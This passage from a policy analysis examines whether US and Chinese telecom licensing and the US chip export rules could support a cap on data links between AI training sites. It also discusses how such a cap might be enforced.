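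The requirement also isn't fully in force. Some of the 2026 rules took effect on September 25, but the FCC (2026) indefinitely delayed many others, including the section that sets out who needs a license. The agency had planned a one-time survey to count the companies that own terminal equipment. The survey had not taken place by August, and INCOMPAS (2026) asked the FCC to adopt no more rules for these companies until it was done. A regulator should likewise survey the links between AI sites first, since it can't set or enforce a cap without knowing which links exist.

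Under the 2026 order, an application that meets ten standards will normally skip Team Telecom's security review, and Team Telecom can object only in narrow and compelling circumstances. A company that already holds a recent license with a security agreement can meet the first standard if it has no new large shareholders. The other standards cover matters such as foreign ownership, physical security and reporting security incidents within 72 hours. None of the ten limits capacity. Large cloud companies are among the most likely to qualify, so the FCC is reducing case-by-case review for many of the companies that a link cap would most affect.

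### Fiber on land

The 1921 law exempts cables that lie wholly within the continental United States, including both ends, so Microsoft's fiber between Wisconsin and Atlanta needs no cable license, and neither would the 4,800 km ring in Epoch AI's design. But the FCC requires a license for a submarine cable that runs partly outside American territorial waters, even if both ends are in the United States. If a regulator capped only licensed cables, developers would connect coastal AI sites over land instead.

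Telecom carriers on land need federal authorization under section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934. But the FCC gave domestic carriers a blanket authorization in 1999, so a carrier does not normally have to apply before building a new line between states. Carriers that offer international service have to apply individually, and the FCC can revoke their authorization, as it did in 2021 for China Telecom's American subsidiary on national security grounds.

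A company that lays or leases fiber only for its own traffic isn't acting as a common carrier, a company that sells communications service to the public, so it needs no section 214 authorization to connect its own sites. It does need permission to dig along roads and railways or across private land, which can take a long time to get. The authorities that grant it consider traffic, safety and the environment, not data rates. If the company leases strands in an existing cable, it may not need a construction permit, and it doesn't need one to replace its transponders.

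The United States would probably need a new statute to cap private links between AI sites. The FCC could try to add conditions to carriers' blanket authorization, such as requiring them to report any wavelength they sell to an AI site, but those conditions would not cover the largest cloud companies, which run their own networks.

### China's licenses and gateways

China's system gives the government much more control over who may carry data. Under its 2000 telecommunications regulations, a company needs a license from the telecom ministry to sell telecom services. Only companies with at least 51% state ownership may run the basic networks. In practice, a few state-controlled carriers own nearly all long-haul fiber and lease capacity to datacenter owners. A company that sells telecom services without a license can lose the income and be fined several times that amount.

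International traffic has to pass through gateways that the ministry has approved. A 2017 notice also barred companies from setting up or leasing their own cross-border channels without the ministry's approval. Carriers could still lease international private lines to customers for internal office use, but they had to keep records of these customers and tell them not to use the lines to connect datacenters in China and abroad for a telecom business.

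This limits what a link can be used for rather than its speed, but it applies directly to links between datacenters. It is less clear whether it would cover a pooled run. A company that trains its own model at two of its own sites isn't selling a telecom service, but the run would hardly count as office use either. The gateway rule also doesn't cover links inside China.

The Chinese government could probably impose a link cap faster than the American government, because it could instruct a handful of carriers that already know their customers. Other countries would have more difficulty checking China's cap, because the government controls the carriers that keep the records. Treaty inspectors would therefore need access to the equipment at the AI sites.

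### The limit on links between chips

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips to China from October 2022 in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). One of its tests was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the threshold as 600 gigabytes per second, adding up both directions and all connections except those to memory. Exporters needed a license for chips at or above this rate, and the bureau would normally refuse it.

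This limit was far looser than any plausible link cap. A single chip just under it could send about 2.4 Tbit/s in each direction, more than the 1.6 Tbit/s that synchronous training needs between sites in the two-site example. Chips that share one model need much faster links than two sites do.

The rule also had a threshold for computing speed and applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, so Nvidia could comply by slowing the links and leaving the computing speed for AI training unchanged. It sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with links of 400 GB/s instead of 600 and 900 GB/s.

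The Chinese company DeepSeek later used 2,048 H800s to train DeepSeek-V3 in about two months. Its engineers wrote software to make better use of the slower links. The run shows that the chips were good enough to train a leading model, but DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s, so it is unclear how much the slower links delayed training.

By then, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had already replaced the paragraph containing the data-rate test in October 2023. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that chips under the old limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications". The new rule used computing speed and performance density, which is roughly computing speed divided by the chip's area, and exceeding either threshold could trigger controls. An official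 said the density test was meant to stop companies from combining many smaller chips to match a large one. Developers who pool capped sites do the same on a much larger scale.

The 2022 limit failed partly because it was mild. If a chip spends a fifth of each training step exchanging data, slowing its links from 600 to 400 GB/s makes the exchange take 1.5 times as long but lengthens the whole step by only 10%. Slowing them from 900 to 400 GB/s lengthens the step by 25%. An 80 Gbit/s cap between the two example sites would lengthen a 10-second exchange to 200 seconds, a delay that software tuning could not make up for in ordinary synchronous training.

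But developers also have a much stronger way around a link cap. DeepSeek had to make up for links a little less than half as fast as the H100's, while low-communication training can cut the traffic between sites a hundredfold. The chip case is therefore weak evidence against a cap on synchronous training, but it gives good reason to doubt any claim that a slower link will stop developers who have time to adapt.

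The government responded by turning to measures of computing power instead of lowering the 600 GB/s limit. A developer can't get around those measures by communicating less. If link caps failed in the same way, the corresponding step would be to lower the per-site compute cap or count linked sites together.

A link cap has one advantage over an export rule, which is that a regulator with authority over working links could lower their limits without recovering any equipment. The bureau could stop new sales of the H800, but chips already in China stayed there and remained useful for years.

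### Applying these powers to links between AI sites

Of these regimes, only the chip rule set a number for how much data could move. The cable rules require companies to report capacity, and officials reviewing Pacific Light cited high capacity as one reason for concern, but officials did not make a lower speed a condition of approval in either case. A regulator could borrow definitions, forms and inspection powers from telecom law, but it would need evidence about training to justify a specific cap.

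It is uncertain whether the FCC could impose a capacity limit on submarine cables under its present powers. The 1921 law names security as a reason to withhold or revoke a license, but the license terms it expressly allows concern fair rates and service. The FCC holds that it can also attach conditions for security, such as the agreements with Google and Meta, and a capacity limit could be another. But Team Telecom must base its recommendations on credible evidence of a risk to national security or law enforcement. It would have to argue that the risk came from what the cables' owners might train, whereas its usual concerns are spying and foreign control.

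On land, it would be simpler to attach the cap to the AI site than to the cable. The law that set the per-site compute cap would already identify each site and its owner. It could grant a blanket permit for links up to the total allowed and require individual approval for anything above that. The owner would report available capacity, including capacity on equipment that a carrier operates for it. This would avoid the dispute over who "operates" a cable and would also cover radio and laser links.

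The penalties would have to be much heavier than those in the 1921 law, because a developer might accept even a large fine to gain a few months on its competitors. Suspending the site's permission to run its accelerators would be harder to ignore, and the regulator could do it without a court order to dig up a cable. The regulator would need to act within weeks, so the law could allow an immediate temporary suspension with a hearing soon afterward.

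Links between countries would need permission at both ends. Pacific Light shows that one government can keep a cable from serving a particular landing point, even when the other end is ready to accept it. If the United States and another country both had link caps, the lower cap would limit the route. But either government could exempt a link that its own companies wanted, and the other would then have to decide whether to refuse the cable altogether.
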